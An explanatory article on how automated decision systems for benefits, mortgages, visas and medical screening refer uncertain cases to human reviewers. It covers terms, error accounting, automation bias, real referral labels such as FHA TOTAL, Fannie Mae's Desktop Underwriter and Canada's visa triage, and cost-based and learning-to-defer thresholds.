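# Referring uncertain AI decisions to human review

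## What does it mean to refer a case to a person?

Many organisations use software to decide on loans, insurance claims, welfare benefits, visas and medical screening. Often, the software can approve a case, reject it, or refer it, which means sending it to a person instead of deciding it. Organisations intend referral as a safeguard. The software should decide the cases it can settle reliably and leave the rest to people, so that there are fewer wrong decisions than if the software worked alone.

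Suppose a woman claims housing support. Her bank records show wages every month until March, none in April and May, and wages again from June. Her form doesn't mention the gap. She may have been ill, between jobs, or working for cash, and what she is entitled to depends on which of these is true.

The system either approves the claim and payments start, or rejects it and a refusal letter goes out. Both are automatic decisions, meaning that they take effect without anyone looking at the case. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making from the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, gives a very similar example: software that works out whether someone is entitled to a benefit, and how much to pay, with no meaningful human involvement.

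If the system refers the claim, nothing takes effect yet. The file joins a queue until a caseworker opens it, sees the gap, perhaps telephones the claimant, and decides. The call can give the caseworker information the software lacks. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) assumes in its mathematical model that the person has such information, and this is much of the reason for involving a person. In the simplest design it describes, the software scores each case between 0 and 1, and two cut-offs divide the scale. The software rejects cases below the lower cut-off, approves those above the upper one, and refers those in between to a person. A referral therefore implies nothing bad about the claimant. However, the claimant has to wait, and the review takes up a caseworker's time, so no office can refer every case.

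### The words for it

Computer scientists have studied referral since at least 1970 and have given it a confusing set of names. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, use the oldest terms, in which a model "rejects" or "abstains". Madras and colleagues call it deferral, and their model outputs PASS. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, group deferral and the reject option under selective prediction. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), who write about companies deploying AI agents in *READY or Not*, call it escalation. All of these count as referral when the case goes to a person.

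The word "reject" has different meanings in different sources. For Hendrickx and colleagues, a model with a reject option is a function that returns either a prediction or a blank, and the blank is the rejection. The model rejects its own prediction, so the applicant has not been turned down. A rejection rate of 10% in a paper therefore means that the model declined to predict in a tenth of cases, while at a lender it means that the lender turned away a tenth of its applicants. Commercial products tend to use the word as the lender does. In the documentation of one platform for screening customers and transactions, Socure's *Decisions*, REJECT means denying the request, and REVIEW sends the case to a person. The research literature also has another sense, in which a human overseer "rejects" a machine's prediction by replacing it with her own.

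"Abstention" is misleading in a different way, because a system can abstain without anyone taking over the case. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention in language models, defines it as the refusal to answer a query, which covers a chatbot that outputs "I don't know" or turns down a harmful request. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), abstention often means falling back on a default ranking or withholding an automated action. A referral has to send the case to someone. If the system abstains on the housing claim and nobody takes over, the claimant gets no decision, which for a tenant behind on her rent is much like a refusal.

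### Deciding afresh and checking

"Human review" covers two different jobs. A caseworker may get the file of a referred case without a proposed answer and work out the entitlement herself. Or she may check a recommendation, an outcome that the system proposes to a person who has the final say. For example, her screen shows "reject, undeclared income", and she confirms or changes it.

*AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of systems that combine human and machine decisions, distinguishes checking a machine's prediction from deciding afresh by what the person receives and returns. A checker receives the case and the machine's prediction, applies her own expertise, and returns "accept" or "reject". A person who decides afresh receives the case, applies her expertise, and returns her own decision. *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-generated Guidance* (Banerjee,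 Sayin and colleagues, 2026) describes deciding afresh as part of a "separation of responsibilities", in which either the person or the machine is responsible for any given case.

An office can easily turn a fresh decision into a check without noticing, by referring the housing claim but leaving the system's best guess on the screen. It can also combine the two on purpose, by asking the caseworker for a provisional decision before she sees the system's recommendation. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) calls this a human-first workflow, as opposed to an AI-first workflow, in which she sees the recommendation at the start.

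Evidence about one job may not apply to the other, partly because people make different mistakes in each. Someone who decides afresh can misread a bank statement, but she has no wrong answer from the AI to sway her. A checker sees the AI's answer before she looks at anything else, and agreeing with it is the least work. *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models* (Banerjee, Teso and Passerini, 2023) describes problems with both jobs, since experts may anchor on the machine's decisions and get no help at all with the cases it passes to them.

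The cases differ too. Referred claims are the odd and doubtful ones, while a person checking recommendations may see an office's whole intake, most of it routine. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, add that the mix of cases may change how a person judges, although research on referral commonly assumes that it doesn't. They imagine an airport screener whose software sends her only bags with sharp-looking but harmless objects in them. She learns to wave such objects through, and may then do the same with a dangerous one.

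Finally, the same accuracy score can mean very different things. If a system's recommendations are right 95% of the time, a checker who confirms every one without opening a file is also 95% accurate. A caseworker who decides the difficult referred claims afresh and gets 95% right has done a much harder task. Bondi and colleagues observe that most earlier research assumed that people behave the same in a team with AI as they do alone. Applying a figure from one job to the other relies on a version of that assumption.

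### Measuring the system and the person

An example with invented figures helps explain the terms researchers use for how well these arrangements perform. Suppose an office receives 1,000 housing claims a month.

Coverage is the share of cases that a system decides automatically. If an office's system decides 800 of 1,000 claims this way, its coverage is 80%. Higher coverage saves staff time, but Hendrickx and colleagues describe a trade-off between coverage and accuracy, because a model can raise its accuracy by predicting only where it is most confident, and it then decides fewer cases.

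That trade works only if the system is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. Of 100 claims that it marks as 90% certain, it should get about 90 right. If it gets only 70 right, an office that lets it decide all 100 will have 30 mistakes instead of the 10 it expected.

The remaining 200 claims go to caseworkers, and in this office each arrives with a recommendation. Suppose 60 of the recommendations are wrong and the caseworkers correct 45 of them. The catch rate, which is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers correct, is then 75%.

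The other 15 are cases of over-reliance, which Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define as accepting incorrect advice. A caseworker over-relies if she confirms a refusal for undeclared income when the claimant was in fact in hospital. Under-reliance is the opposite mistake, rejecting advice that is correct, as when she overturns a refusal although the claimant really did earn too much. Say that this happens with 7 of the 140 right recommendations. (Some authors use "over-reliance" more widely. The definition in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also takes in delegating to a system when such delegation is undesirable, and on that reading an office can over-rely before any caseworker sits down, simply by setting coverage too high.)

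Altogether the caseworkers changed 52 of the 200 recommendations, an override rate of 26%. That figure doesn't prove they were vigilant. If they had corrected only 10 wrong recommendations and overturned 42 right ones, the override rate would still be 26%, but the catch rate would be 17%. Raees and Papangelis make the same point about agreement, since how often people agree with a system doesn't show whether they were right to agree. To calculate the catch rate, the office has to find out which recommendations were wrong, and its ordinary records may not include that information.

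One explanation for over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. For example, the caseworker confirms the refusal because the system marked the gap as undeclared income, even though the hospital letter is in the file. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of evidence on AI risks, applies the term both to acting on incorrect advice and to overlooking problems that a system fails to flag. In an older definition, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes in a discussion of hiring, Mosier and colleagues call these commission errors and omission errors. The caseworker would make an omission error if the system didn't highlight April and May and she, used to reading the highlighted lines, didn't notice that the wages had stopped.

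### Where errors survive

Some of the office's errors are among the automatic decisions. If 3% of the 800 are wrong, that makes 24 claims with errors that no person has seen. The system flagged none of them as uncertain, or they would have gone to the queue. Better caseworkers can't catch these errors, because the files never reach them. Spot checks cover only a sample of the files, and the ICO's draft guidance says they don't amount to meaningful human involvement, partly because some decisions will never be checked.

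Another 15 errors are in reviewed cases where the caseworker agreed with a wrong recommendation. The office's records show 148 claims on which she reviewed and confirmed the recommendation, and nothing in them distinguishes these 15 from the 133 she was right to confirm. This is silent over-reliance, in which the file shows a completed human review and no trace of the error.

The claim with the missing wages could go wrong whether or not the system refers it to a caseworker. The system may treat two months without wages as two months without income and approve the claim with high confidence. If the claimant was working for cash, the office unknowingly overpays her. Or the system may refer the claim with a recommendation to reject, and the caseworker may agree. If the claimant had no wages because she spent the spring in hospital, she wrongly loses her support, even though the file appears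 to show careful human review.

Caseworkers also erred when they overturned the 7 correct recommendations, but each reversal left a visible disagreement that a supervisor can look into. A caseworker who decides a case afresh can get it wrong too. Madras and colleagues count such errors in full, defining the system's total loss as the model's loss on the cases it decides plus the person's loss on the cases it refers.

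For an office whose referrals come with recommendations, the share of all cases that go wrong in the two hidden places is:

coverage × error rate of automatic decisions + (1 − coverage) × share of recommendations that are wrong × (1 − catch rate)

With the invented figures, this is 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.039, or 39 claims in every 1,000. The 7 mistaken overrides bring the total to 46. The system alone would get 84 wrong, so review removes a little under half of the errors.

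The formula also shows why the safeguard depends on routing (which cases reach a person) as much as on review (what the person does with them). If the caseworkers caught every wrong recommendation they saw, the 24 errors among the automatic decisions would remain. If routing were perfect, so that all 84 wrong cases were among the 200 that people see, caseworkers with a catch rate of 75% would still miss 21.

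Chatrath and colleagues argue that a company can't decide whether to deploy an agent just from knowing that it gets 80% of cases right. The company also needs to know how well it can pick out the other 20% and pass them to people, and what the review costs. The researchers therefore evaluate the agent together with the rule for involving people.

The two halves also interact, since which cases should be referred depends on who will review them. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that detects skin cancer but is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. If the doctor who would review those cases is even worse at recognising them, the patient may be better off with the model's uncertain answer.

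## How do working systems define the referral category?

In the simplest design, a case goes to a person because its score falls between two cut-offs. Organisations that run such systems also refer cases for reasons that have little to do with the score. A housing office could meet five different triggers in a single morning:

| Trigger | Example | What the caseworker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | The claim scores 0.52, near the middle of the scale | Weigh the evidence and decide |
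| A rule or exception | The claimant works for the housing office, and policy sends all staff claims to a person | Follow the procedure for staff claims |
| Missing or unreadable data | The scan of the tenancy agreement is blank | Get a readable copy before deciding |
| A proposed refusal | The claimant's income appears to be over the limit, and only a person may refuse | Test the grounds for refusal |
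| Random selection for audit | The system would have approved the claim, but a lottery picked it for checking | Decide without assuming a fault, and record whether the system was right |

The caseworker needs to know which trigger caused the referral. If she sees only the word "refer", she may search the audited claim for a fault that isn't there, or refuse the claim with the blank scan for lack of evidence when a phone call would have produced a readable copy. But the labels in several widely used systems cover more than one trigger.

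### Mortgages

The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), part of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), insures lenders against losses on home loans. Lenders must run almost every application for this insurance through a statistical formula called TOTAL, which returns either Accept or Refer. HUD's current *TOTAL Scorecard* page defines Accept to mean that the FHA will insure the loan without a manual underwriting review, with some exceptions. (Underwriting means judging whether a borrower can repay and whether the loan meets the rules.) Refer means that an FHA-authorised underwriter must assess the application.

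HUD also forbids lenders to accept or deny a loan on TOTAL's assessment alone, but the amount of human work depends heavily on the result. Under HUD's *II.A.4.a. Underwriting with an Automated Underwriting System* (2015), a section of the FHA handbook, a lender with an Accept verifies the data behind the score but mostly doesn't have to analyse the borrower's credit history. After a Refer, or any result the handbook doesn't define, the underwriter has to do the full analysis.

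Some applications go to manual underwriting even though TOTAL accepted them. The 2015 text required this if the borrower had $1,000 or more in disputed bad debts, had come out of bankruptcy within the past two years, or had business income that had fallen by more than 20%. It also required manual underwriting if the file contained information that TOTAL couldn't evaluate. UHM's *FHA Manual Underwriting Job Aid*, a lender's internal guide, lists a similar mix of common reasons. FHA files can therefore reach an underwriter because of high predicted risk, a fixed rule or missing data. Depending on the reason, she has to look into a disputed debt, read a document that TOTAL couldn't evaluate, or assess whether a high-risk borrower has savings or other strengths that make up for the risk.

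A rule change can also move borrowers into or out of the referral category while their finances stay the same. In 2013, HUD told lenders to downgrade an Accept to a Refer for anyone with a credit score below 620 and debts above 43% of income. The FHA lifted that requirement in August 2016. Brooks (2019), in *Manual Underwriting for Higher-Risk FHA Loans*, reports that by March 2019 lenders had to manually underwrite applicants with low scores and high debts.

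Fannie Mae, a company that buys mortgages from lenders, has four categories in its Desktop Underwriter software: Approve/Eligible, Approve/Ineligible, Refer with Caution and Out of Scope. Fannie Mae's *B3-2-07, Refer with Caution Recommendations* (2023) defines "Refer with Caution" as a level of risk that the company does not accept for loans assessed by the software, although the name suggests doubt. If the data were accurate, Fannie Mae won't buy the loan based on that assessment.

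The company tells the lender to check the data, look for relevant information that the software didn't have, and resubmit the file if anything changes. The lender should also ask whether exceptional circumstances explain any serious credit problems. If the result stands, the lender "may" underwrite the loan manually under separate rules.

*Out of Scope Recommendations*, a Fannie Mae rule from 2009, applies the label Out of Scope when the software can't assess the product, mortgage or borrower. The lender must then underwrite the loan manually. Unlike Refer with Caution, which means the software made a firm finding against the borrower, Out of Scope implies no finding against her. Neither label means that the software was unsure.

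Approve/Ineligible applies when the borrower's credit risk is acceptable but the loan breaks a product rule or has a combination of features that Fannie Mae doesn't currently want in the loans it buys. The borrower can often fix the problem, and Fannie Mae's *B3-2-06, Approve/Ineligible Recommendations* (2023) suggests a larger down payment or proof of additional income.

The software can also attach warnings to a file without referring it. Fannie Mae's *B3-2-11, DU Underwriting Findings Report* (2022) lists several "potential red flag" messages, including one for an unusually high number of resubmissions, which may mean that someone is manipulating the data. These messages don't change the recommendation, so a lender can receive both an approval and a warning for the same loan, and must still follow up the warning.

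### Identity checks and eye screening

The screening platform Socure defines REVIEW as the result for an evaluation that "requires human assessment". The definition doesn't specify what triggers a review. Each workflow's rules determine that, so REVIEW could follow from a mismatched address at one bank and from a random check at another. Reviewers have to trace the label back to scores and reason codes to learn what kind of problem they have. Workflows can also include custom results such as RESUBMIT, which would let a business keep unreadable passport photos out of the queue for suspicious ones. Unlike the FHA, Socure lets the software refuse people without a reviewer, through an automated REJECT.

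In medical screening, "refer" can mean that the software has reached a result. The IDx-DR device examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*, its two results are "more than mild diabetic retinopathy detected: refer to an eye care professional" and a negative result with advice to screen again in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor to analyse, the device returns a separate output, "insufficient quality".

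These outputs go to different people. After a positive result, an eye specialist examines the patient. After "insufficient quality", the clinic's camera operator tries again, using the software's feedback on what went wrong. A patient with no result should always have an immediate retest or see an eye care provider, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's summary of the evidence, which is reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*. The summary also includes a warning that if the device still can't produce a result after eye drops have widened the pupils, the patient may have a cataract or retinopathy that threatens her sight. An unreadable image can therefore be a sign of serious disease, which a clinic could miss if it treated the image as a technical fault and sent the patient home.

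In the trial behind the device's authorisation, 892 people completed all the procedures. The device gave an "insufficient quality" result or no output for 33 of them, and the experts who provided the reference diagnoses couldn't analyse the images of another 40. Among the remaining 819, the device detected 173 of the 198 people with more than mild retinopathy. Its specificity, the share of people without the condition whom it correctly cleared, was 89.5%, which implies that about 65 of the roughly 238 people with a "refer" result, or 27%, didn't have the condition. That share would probably be higher in an ordinary clinic, because the trial deliberately recruited people at greater risk.

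The specialist who sees referred patients can correct the device's false alarms. The 25 people whose disease the device missed are worse off, because in normal use they would be advised to return in a year and no clinician would need to look at their images.

Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* lists the same three outputs for a later version of the device. Innolitics also lists them for AEYE-DS, a product from another manufacturer.

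### Canada's visa triage

In an asymmetric design, the software may approve a case by itself, but only a person may refuse it. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) applies this design to visitor visas. IRCC began in 2018 with online applications from China and India, and in January 2022 it added a model for applications from all other countries.

To get a visa, an applicant must be eligible, which includes showing that she will leave at the end of her stay, and admissible, which involves security and criminality checks. The software approves eligibility for straightforward applications, such as some from people whom Canada has approved for a visit in the past ten years. An officer then checks admissibility and makes the final decision. The software sorts all other applications by complexity and sends them to officers, who assess eligibility themselves. IRCC's *AI and Automation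 for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a briefing note for the immigration minister, states that none of the department's automated systems can refuse an application or recommend a refusal.

For visitor visas, the software approves only part of the case. The Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department* lists two other programmes, the electronic travel authorisation and a temporary scheme for emergency travel from Ukraine, in which software makes the final approval on some applications. Medicare's WISeR programme in the United States also allows only people to issue refusals.

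Canada's referral category contains every application whose eligibility the software did not approve, whether because a bank statement was missing, the travel history was unusual or the case was weak. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) studied the department's official impact assessment and found little detail on which features the software uses or how it defines its tiers of complexity.

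The main argument for an asymmetric design is that a wrong refusal harms the applicant, while a wrong approval doesn't. An applicant who is wrongly refused may miss a wedding or a birth and fear that the refusal will count against her next time. In the visitor visa system, an officer still carries out the security checks after a wrong approval. IRCC applies this reasoning in its assessment, which rates the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the software automates only positive findings.

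IRCC's briefing *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) reports that the system also allowed officers to assess the eligibility of simple files 87% faster. Finally, a named official is accountable for every refusal, which matters where the law requires a person to be involved.

Wrong approvals can go unnoticed because, once the software has approved eligibility, the officer normally moves on to admissibility and reconsiders eligibility only if she comes across something that affects it. IRCC sends a percentage of these applications for full human review to check that the system works as intended. The briefing does not give the percentage, and the value of the check depends heavily on it.

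The design also changes the mix of applications that officers see. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applications should be refused. The software approves the eligibility of 600 and gets 10 of those wrong. The remaining 400 then include 90 that should be refused, or 22.5%, compared with 10% of all applications. An officer who works only on this queue sees ineligible applicants more than twice as often as before and may grow more suspicious, although 310 of the 400 applicants are eligible.

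The officer may also count the same fact twice. Suppose the software refers an application instead of approving it because the applicant has little money in the bank. The officer sees the low balance and counts it against the applicant. If she then counts the referral as a second mark against the applicant, she is counting the low balance again.

IRCC has taken precautions to keep officers from being biased against applications its triage software doesn't approve. According to the impact assessment, officers don't learn the triage rules or receive the software's analysis. The department also trains them not to treat the lack of automated approval as a reason to refuse an application. A separate tool, which looks for patterns found in confirmed fraud, helps the department pick applications for extra verification. IRCC doesn't send that tool's results directly to the officers who decide those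 cases, since it recognises that an officer might refuse someone simply because a machine had flagged her.

A referral is hard to hide completely, however. An officer assessing eligibility can work out that the software didn't approve the application, and the training makes sense only if officers sometimes know this. To test whether this knowledge affects them, IRCC could give the same applications to two groups of officers, one working on the referred queue and the other on an unsorted intake, and compare their refusal rates.

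Any such effect could also feed back into the software. Das and colleagues report that the model is a decision tree, which sorts applications through a series of simple tests. They also report that its developers had to adjust for the small number of refusals in their data. Canada's National Research Council, which reviewed the model, endorsed retraining it every three months. If officers became harsher towards referred applications and IRCC trained new versions on their decisions, the software could start referring more people like those the officers had refused.

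### What happens to the applicant

The first effect of a referral is usually delay. In its briefing note for the minister, IRCC acknowledges that complex applications will still take longer than simple ones, whatever the technology. Das and colleagues examined more than 3,200 posts from five online forums about immigration to Canada, of which about 5% dealt with visitor visas. One user wrote that the official processing time had risen from around 210 days to over 390. Another, who was pregnant, needed her parents' help around her due date in November. Canada had already refused them once, and she worried that a second refusal would hurt their future chances.

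People with problems are more likely to post on such forums, so these accounts don't show how common long waits are. They also don't show how much of any wait was due to the triage. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports that people facing refusals, long delays or requests for more documents often have no way of knowing whether automated sorting played any part.

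A referral can also mean more paperwork. The Lenders Network's *FHA Manual Underwriting*, a guide for borrowers, describes an underwriter reading every page of the credit report, every bank statement, two years of tax returns and the borrower's letters of explanation. A borrower whom TOTAL accepts avoids much of this scrutiny.

Sometimes a referral amounts to a refusal, because the reviewer has to apply stricter rules than the software did. The US Department of Agriculture normally limits housing costs to 29% of the borrower's income on the home loans it guarantees. Under its *Update to PITI Ratio Guidelines* (2025), a lender may be able to exceed that limit if the department's software returns an Accept. Otherwise the borrower needs a waiver, which requires housing costs of no more than 32%, a credit score of at least 680 for every applicant, and at least one compensating factor. A borrower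 with housing costs of 31% and a score of 660 may therefore get the loan if the software returns an Accept. If it doesn't, she is ineligible for the waiver, and even an underwriter who finds her application convincing can't approve the loan.

In other cases the reviewer could approve but has little incentive to. A lender that manually underwrites a Refer with Caution loan doesn't get the limited waiver that Fannie Mae offers on loans its software approves, so it remains answerable for more of its promises about the loan's quality. Manual underwriting is also more work, and turning the borrower away may be easier. In its *Selling Guide*, Fannie Mae allows manual underwriting when errors in a credit report led to the referral, for example if there isn't time to get them corrected, but the lender still loses the waiver, even though the mistake was someone else's.

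### What a complete definition must state

A label such as "refer" or "review" leaves out most of what the reviewer and the applicant need to know. For the housing claim with two months of missing wages, a complete definition might read as follows (the time limit is only an example):

- Trigger: wages stop for a month or more and the claim form doesn't explain why.
- Reason given to the reviewer: "No wages in April or May. The form doesn't mention the gap."
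- Reviewer: a caseworker with training in income rules.
- Powers: she may approve, refuse, change the amount, correct the record or ask the claimant for evidence.
- Deadline: ten working days.
- If nobody acts: the claim goes to a named manager on the eleventh day, and any support the claimant already receives continues.

Published definitions tend to cover some of these points well and omit others. HUD specifies which underwriter reviews an FHA loan, and its *II.A.5.d. Final Underwriting Decision (Manual)* (2016) makes that underwriter ultimately responsible for the decision, but its definition of Refer sets no deadline. The instructions for IDx-DR are unusually clear about timing, since a patient with no result needs a retest or an appointment immediately. IRCC is clear that an officer makes the final decision, but much less clear about why a particular application needed a full assessment.

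Designers need to take particular care in defining the reviewer's powers. The caseworker may find that the wages are missing because the bank's data feed failed. If she can only confirm or overturn a refusal, the faulty record stays in place and may trigger another referral next month. She also needs to know whether she is applying the same rules as the software or stricter ones, as in the mortgage examples, because otherwise she can't tell the claimant what evidence would help.

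What happens to a referral when nobody acts on it can undo the rest of the design. If it becomes a refusal after ten days, the office has abandoned the principle that only a person may refuse. If it becomes an approval, the software approves exactly the cases it wasn't supposed to approve alone. Leaving the claim in the queue technically avoids both outcomes, but a tenant who loses her home while waiting is no better off than if the office had refused her. Passing the claim to a manager keeps a person responsible for it, if the manager also has a deadline.

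## How does a system decide that a case is too uncertain?

When a system refers low-confidence claims to a caseworker, someone has to choose how low the confidence must be. The standard method compares the expected cost of a mistake with the cost of a review. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) credits this method to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow.

### The cost rule

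Let p be the probability that a claimant qualifies for housing support, given what is in her file. A wrong approval costs A, a wrong refusal costs R, and a review costs D. Correct decisions cost nothing, and for now the reviewer is always right. The expected costs are then:

- Approve: (1 − p) × A, because approval is a mistake only if she doesn't qualify.
- Refuse: p × R, because refusal is a mistake only if she does.
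- Refer: D, whatever the truth turns out to be.

Suppose a system estimates the probability p that a claim is valid. Let A be the cost of approving an invalid claim, R the cost of refusing a valid one, and D the cost of a human review. Approving has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A, so it is cheaper than a review when p > 1 − D/A. Refusing has an expected cost of p × R, so it is cheaper than a review when p < D/R. Between these two cut-offs, a review is the cheapest option, so the system refers the claim.

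Suppose a wrong approval costs £1,000, a wrong refusal £500 and a review £50. The system should approve a case if the probability that approval is correct is above 1 − 50/1,000 = 0.95, refuse it if that probability is below 50/500 = 0.10, and refer everything in between.

Real caseworkers make mistakes, though. If they wrongly approve 8 of every 100 referred claims and wrongly refuse another 4, their errors cost (8 × £1,000 + 4 × £500) / 100 = £100 per claim. A referral then costs £150 in total, and the band of referred claims shrinks from 0.10–0.95 to 0.30–0.85. Here is what happens to five claims:

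| Chance that she qualifies | Expected cost of approving | Expected cost of refusing | Cheapest option if a referral costs £50 | Cheapest option if a referral costs £150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | £30 | £485 | Approve | Approve |
| 0.90 | £100 | £450 | Refer | Approve |
| 0.50 | £500 | £250 | Refer | Refer |
| 0.20 | £800 | £100 | Refer | Refuse |
| 0.05 | £950 | £25 | Refuse | Refuse |

Less reliable review therefore leads to more automatic decisions, including more automatic refusals. A claimant with a 20% chance of qualifying is referred to a caseworker if reviews are accurate, but refused automatically if they aren't. If a referral cost £333, the two cut-offs would meet at about 0.67 and the system should refer nobody. Hendrickx and colleagues give the cost of a mistake as the general upper limit on what a review should cost, but reviews can stop being worthwhile well below that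 limit.

The costs in this calculation are judgements. An overpayment shows up in the office's accounts, while the tenant bears most of the cost of a wrong refusal. An office that counts only its own losses will therefore set R too low and automatically refuse too many people. If it valued a wrong refusal at £5,000 and a review at £50, the system would refuse only claims with less than a 1% chance of being valid. Canada's visa triage goes further and never lets the software refuse anyone. An officer must decide any refusal, however small the chance that it is wrong. D should also include the cost of the claimant's wait.

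Franc and colleagues state the rule for any number of outcomes. The system finds the outcome with the lowest expected loss and refers the case if even that loss is higher than the loss assigned to a review. An organisation that can't measure mistakes and reviews in the same units can instead set a maximum error rate for its automatic decisions and decide as many cases as possible within that limit. It can also set a minimum share of cases to decide automatically and make as few errors as possible on them. Franc and colleagues proved that all three approaches lead to the same kind of rule, which ranks cases by expected loss and refers those above a cut-off, and that they differ only in where the cut-off is.

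An office that wants at most 3% errors among its automatic decisions shouldn't refer every claim with more than a 3% chance of error. The limit applies to the average, so the office can decide some riskier claims automatically if enough of the others are very safe.

The rule also depends on p being accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and referrals when the estimated probabilities contain errors. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each outcome instead.

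### Coverage and accuracy

Researchers plot the trade-off between coverage and accuracy as a risk-coverage curve, which shows the error rate among automatic decisions at each level of coverage. Chatrath and colleagues use the area under this curve to measure how well an AI agent routes cases, where a smaller area is better. The area is only a rough guide for a particular office because, as Franc and colleagues explain, it corresponds to the expected error rate when coverage is picked at random. Two systems with the same area can have very different error rates at the coverage an office plans to use, such as 80%.

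Accuracy on decided cases is a poor target by itself, because a system can usually improve it by referring more cases. In the example office from the start, the system decided 800 of 1,000 claims and got 24 wrong, so it was 97% accurate on them. Suppose a stricter version decides only 300 claims and gets 3 wrong. Its accuracy rises to 99%, but caseworkers now have 500 more claims to review, and the original system got 479 of those right. At £50 each, the extra reviews cost £25,000. They prevent at most 21 errors, which would have cost £21,000 even if all were wrong approvals.

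A system could decide one obvious claim out of 1,000, refer the rest and have an accuracy of 100%. To compare two systems fairly, an office has to have each decide the same share of claims or add up the cost of all the mistakes and reviews.

### Learning to defer

The cost rule above treats all reviews as equally reliable. It sends a claim to a caseworker because the model's prediction is uncertain, even if she would be just as unsure. Learning to defer is a family of methods that train a system to refer the cases where the person is likely to do better than the model. Madras and colleagues developed the approach, and their skin cancer example shows why it matters who the reviewer is.

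The aim is to minimise the combined errors of the model and the person, which Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, write as:

L(h, r) = E[ (1 − r(x)) × 1{h(x) ≠ y} + r(x) × 1{m ≠ y} ]

Here x is the case file, y is the right answer, h(x) is the model's answer and m is the person's. The term r(x) is 1 if the system refers the case and 0 if it decides. The term 1{…} is 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over all cases. The best policy is to refer a case when:

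P(m = y | x) ≥ max P(y | x)

The system should refer a case when the person's chance of being right about it is at least as high as the probability of the most likely answer, which is the best chance the model could have of being right.

Suppose the model is 60% sure about a claim with unusual foreign tax documents, and caseworkers get such claims right only 55% of the time. The system should keep that claim. If the model is 90% sure about a claim with a gap in wages, but a caseworker who can telephone the claimant is right 97% of the time, the system should refer it. A confidence cut-off of 80% would instead refer the first claim and keep the second.

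This version counts only errors. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) adds a fee, so the cost of consulting someone is a weight times their error plus a fixed fee. If a mistake costs £1,000, the caseworker's seven-point advantage on the claim with the gap saves £70 on average, which justifies a £50 review but not a £100 one.

Standard training methods can't directly minimise such a system's count of errors, because they improve a model in small steps and the count doesn't change smoothly enough for that. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag replaced the count with a smooth substitute. Their method adds "refer" to the answers the model can give. On every past case, training raises the score of the correct answer. If the person got that case right, training raises the score of "refer" too. They proved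 that the substitute is consistent, meaning that the model and referral rule that minimise it also minimise the count of errors.

The method needs examples of the person's decisions, along with the right answers. With several reviewers, the standard procedure collects every reviewer's answer on every training case, so an office with three caseworkers and 10,000 past claims would need 30,000 decisions to train the system. DeSalvo and colleagues developed a procedure that collects at most one reviewer's answer per case. In their experiments, it matched the accuracy of the standard procedure with less than 40% of the answers.

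The system also has to predict where the person will do better, which is harder. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) proved in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* that the part of the system that makes referrals has to be calibrated finely enough to identify which cases the person handles better and which the system does. This calibration is harder to achieve the more expert the person is, and impossible when she relies on information the system can't observe.

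A caseworker may know that a local factory closed in April. The system can learn from past decisions that she does well on claims with missing wages in general, but it can't pick out the claims from that factory's workers. Learning to defer can still work better than a simple cut-off, but it will send her some claims where she has nothing to add and keep others that she would have got right.

*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) extends the choice of who should decide a case to include what extra information that person should get. Information is worth buying for a given expert only if it reduces her expected loss by more than it costs. The best reviewer can therefore change once the information is included. For example, a junior caseworker with an employer's letter may be a better choice than a senior one without it.

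### Busy, tired and changing reviewers

Early work on learning to defer assumed that the reviewer was always available and always equally good. Several papers from 2026 drop one or both assumptions.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model whose uncertain answers go into a queue for human experts. Each referral makes later cases wait longer, so its cost includes that delay as well as the expert's time. The best rule has the same form as the cut-off for approvals above, 1 − D/A, but D, the cost of a referral, now grows with the queue. If a referral effectively costs £50 on a quiet morning, the system should approve claims above 0.95. If a backlog raises the cost to £200, it should approve claims above 0.80.

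Of two claimants with a 90% chance of qualifying, one would then see a caseworker on Monday and the other would be approved automatically on Friday. That may be efficient, but an office would struggle to explain why it treated identical claims differently. In the model, the system also accepts its own answer whenever the queue is full, so new uncertain cases get no human review when the office is busiest.

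Saketos and colleagues also address the problem that a system learning from referrals gets feedback only on the cases it refers. If it overestimates the accuracy of answers with a certain level of confidence, it stops referring them and never gets the evidence that would correct the estimate, unless the office audits some automatic decisions. Their algorithm therefore uses a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy, so it refers more cases at first and fewer as evidence accumulates. In tests on mathematics and medical exam questions, taking account of the queue mattered most when experts couldn't keep up. However, the tests assumed that the experts were always right.

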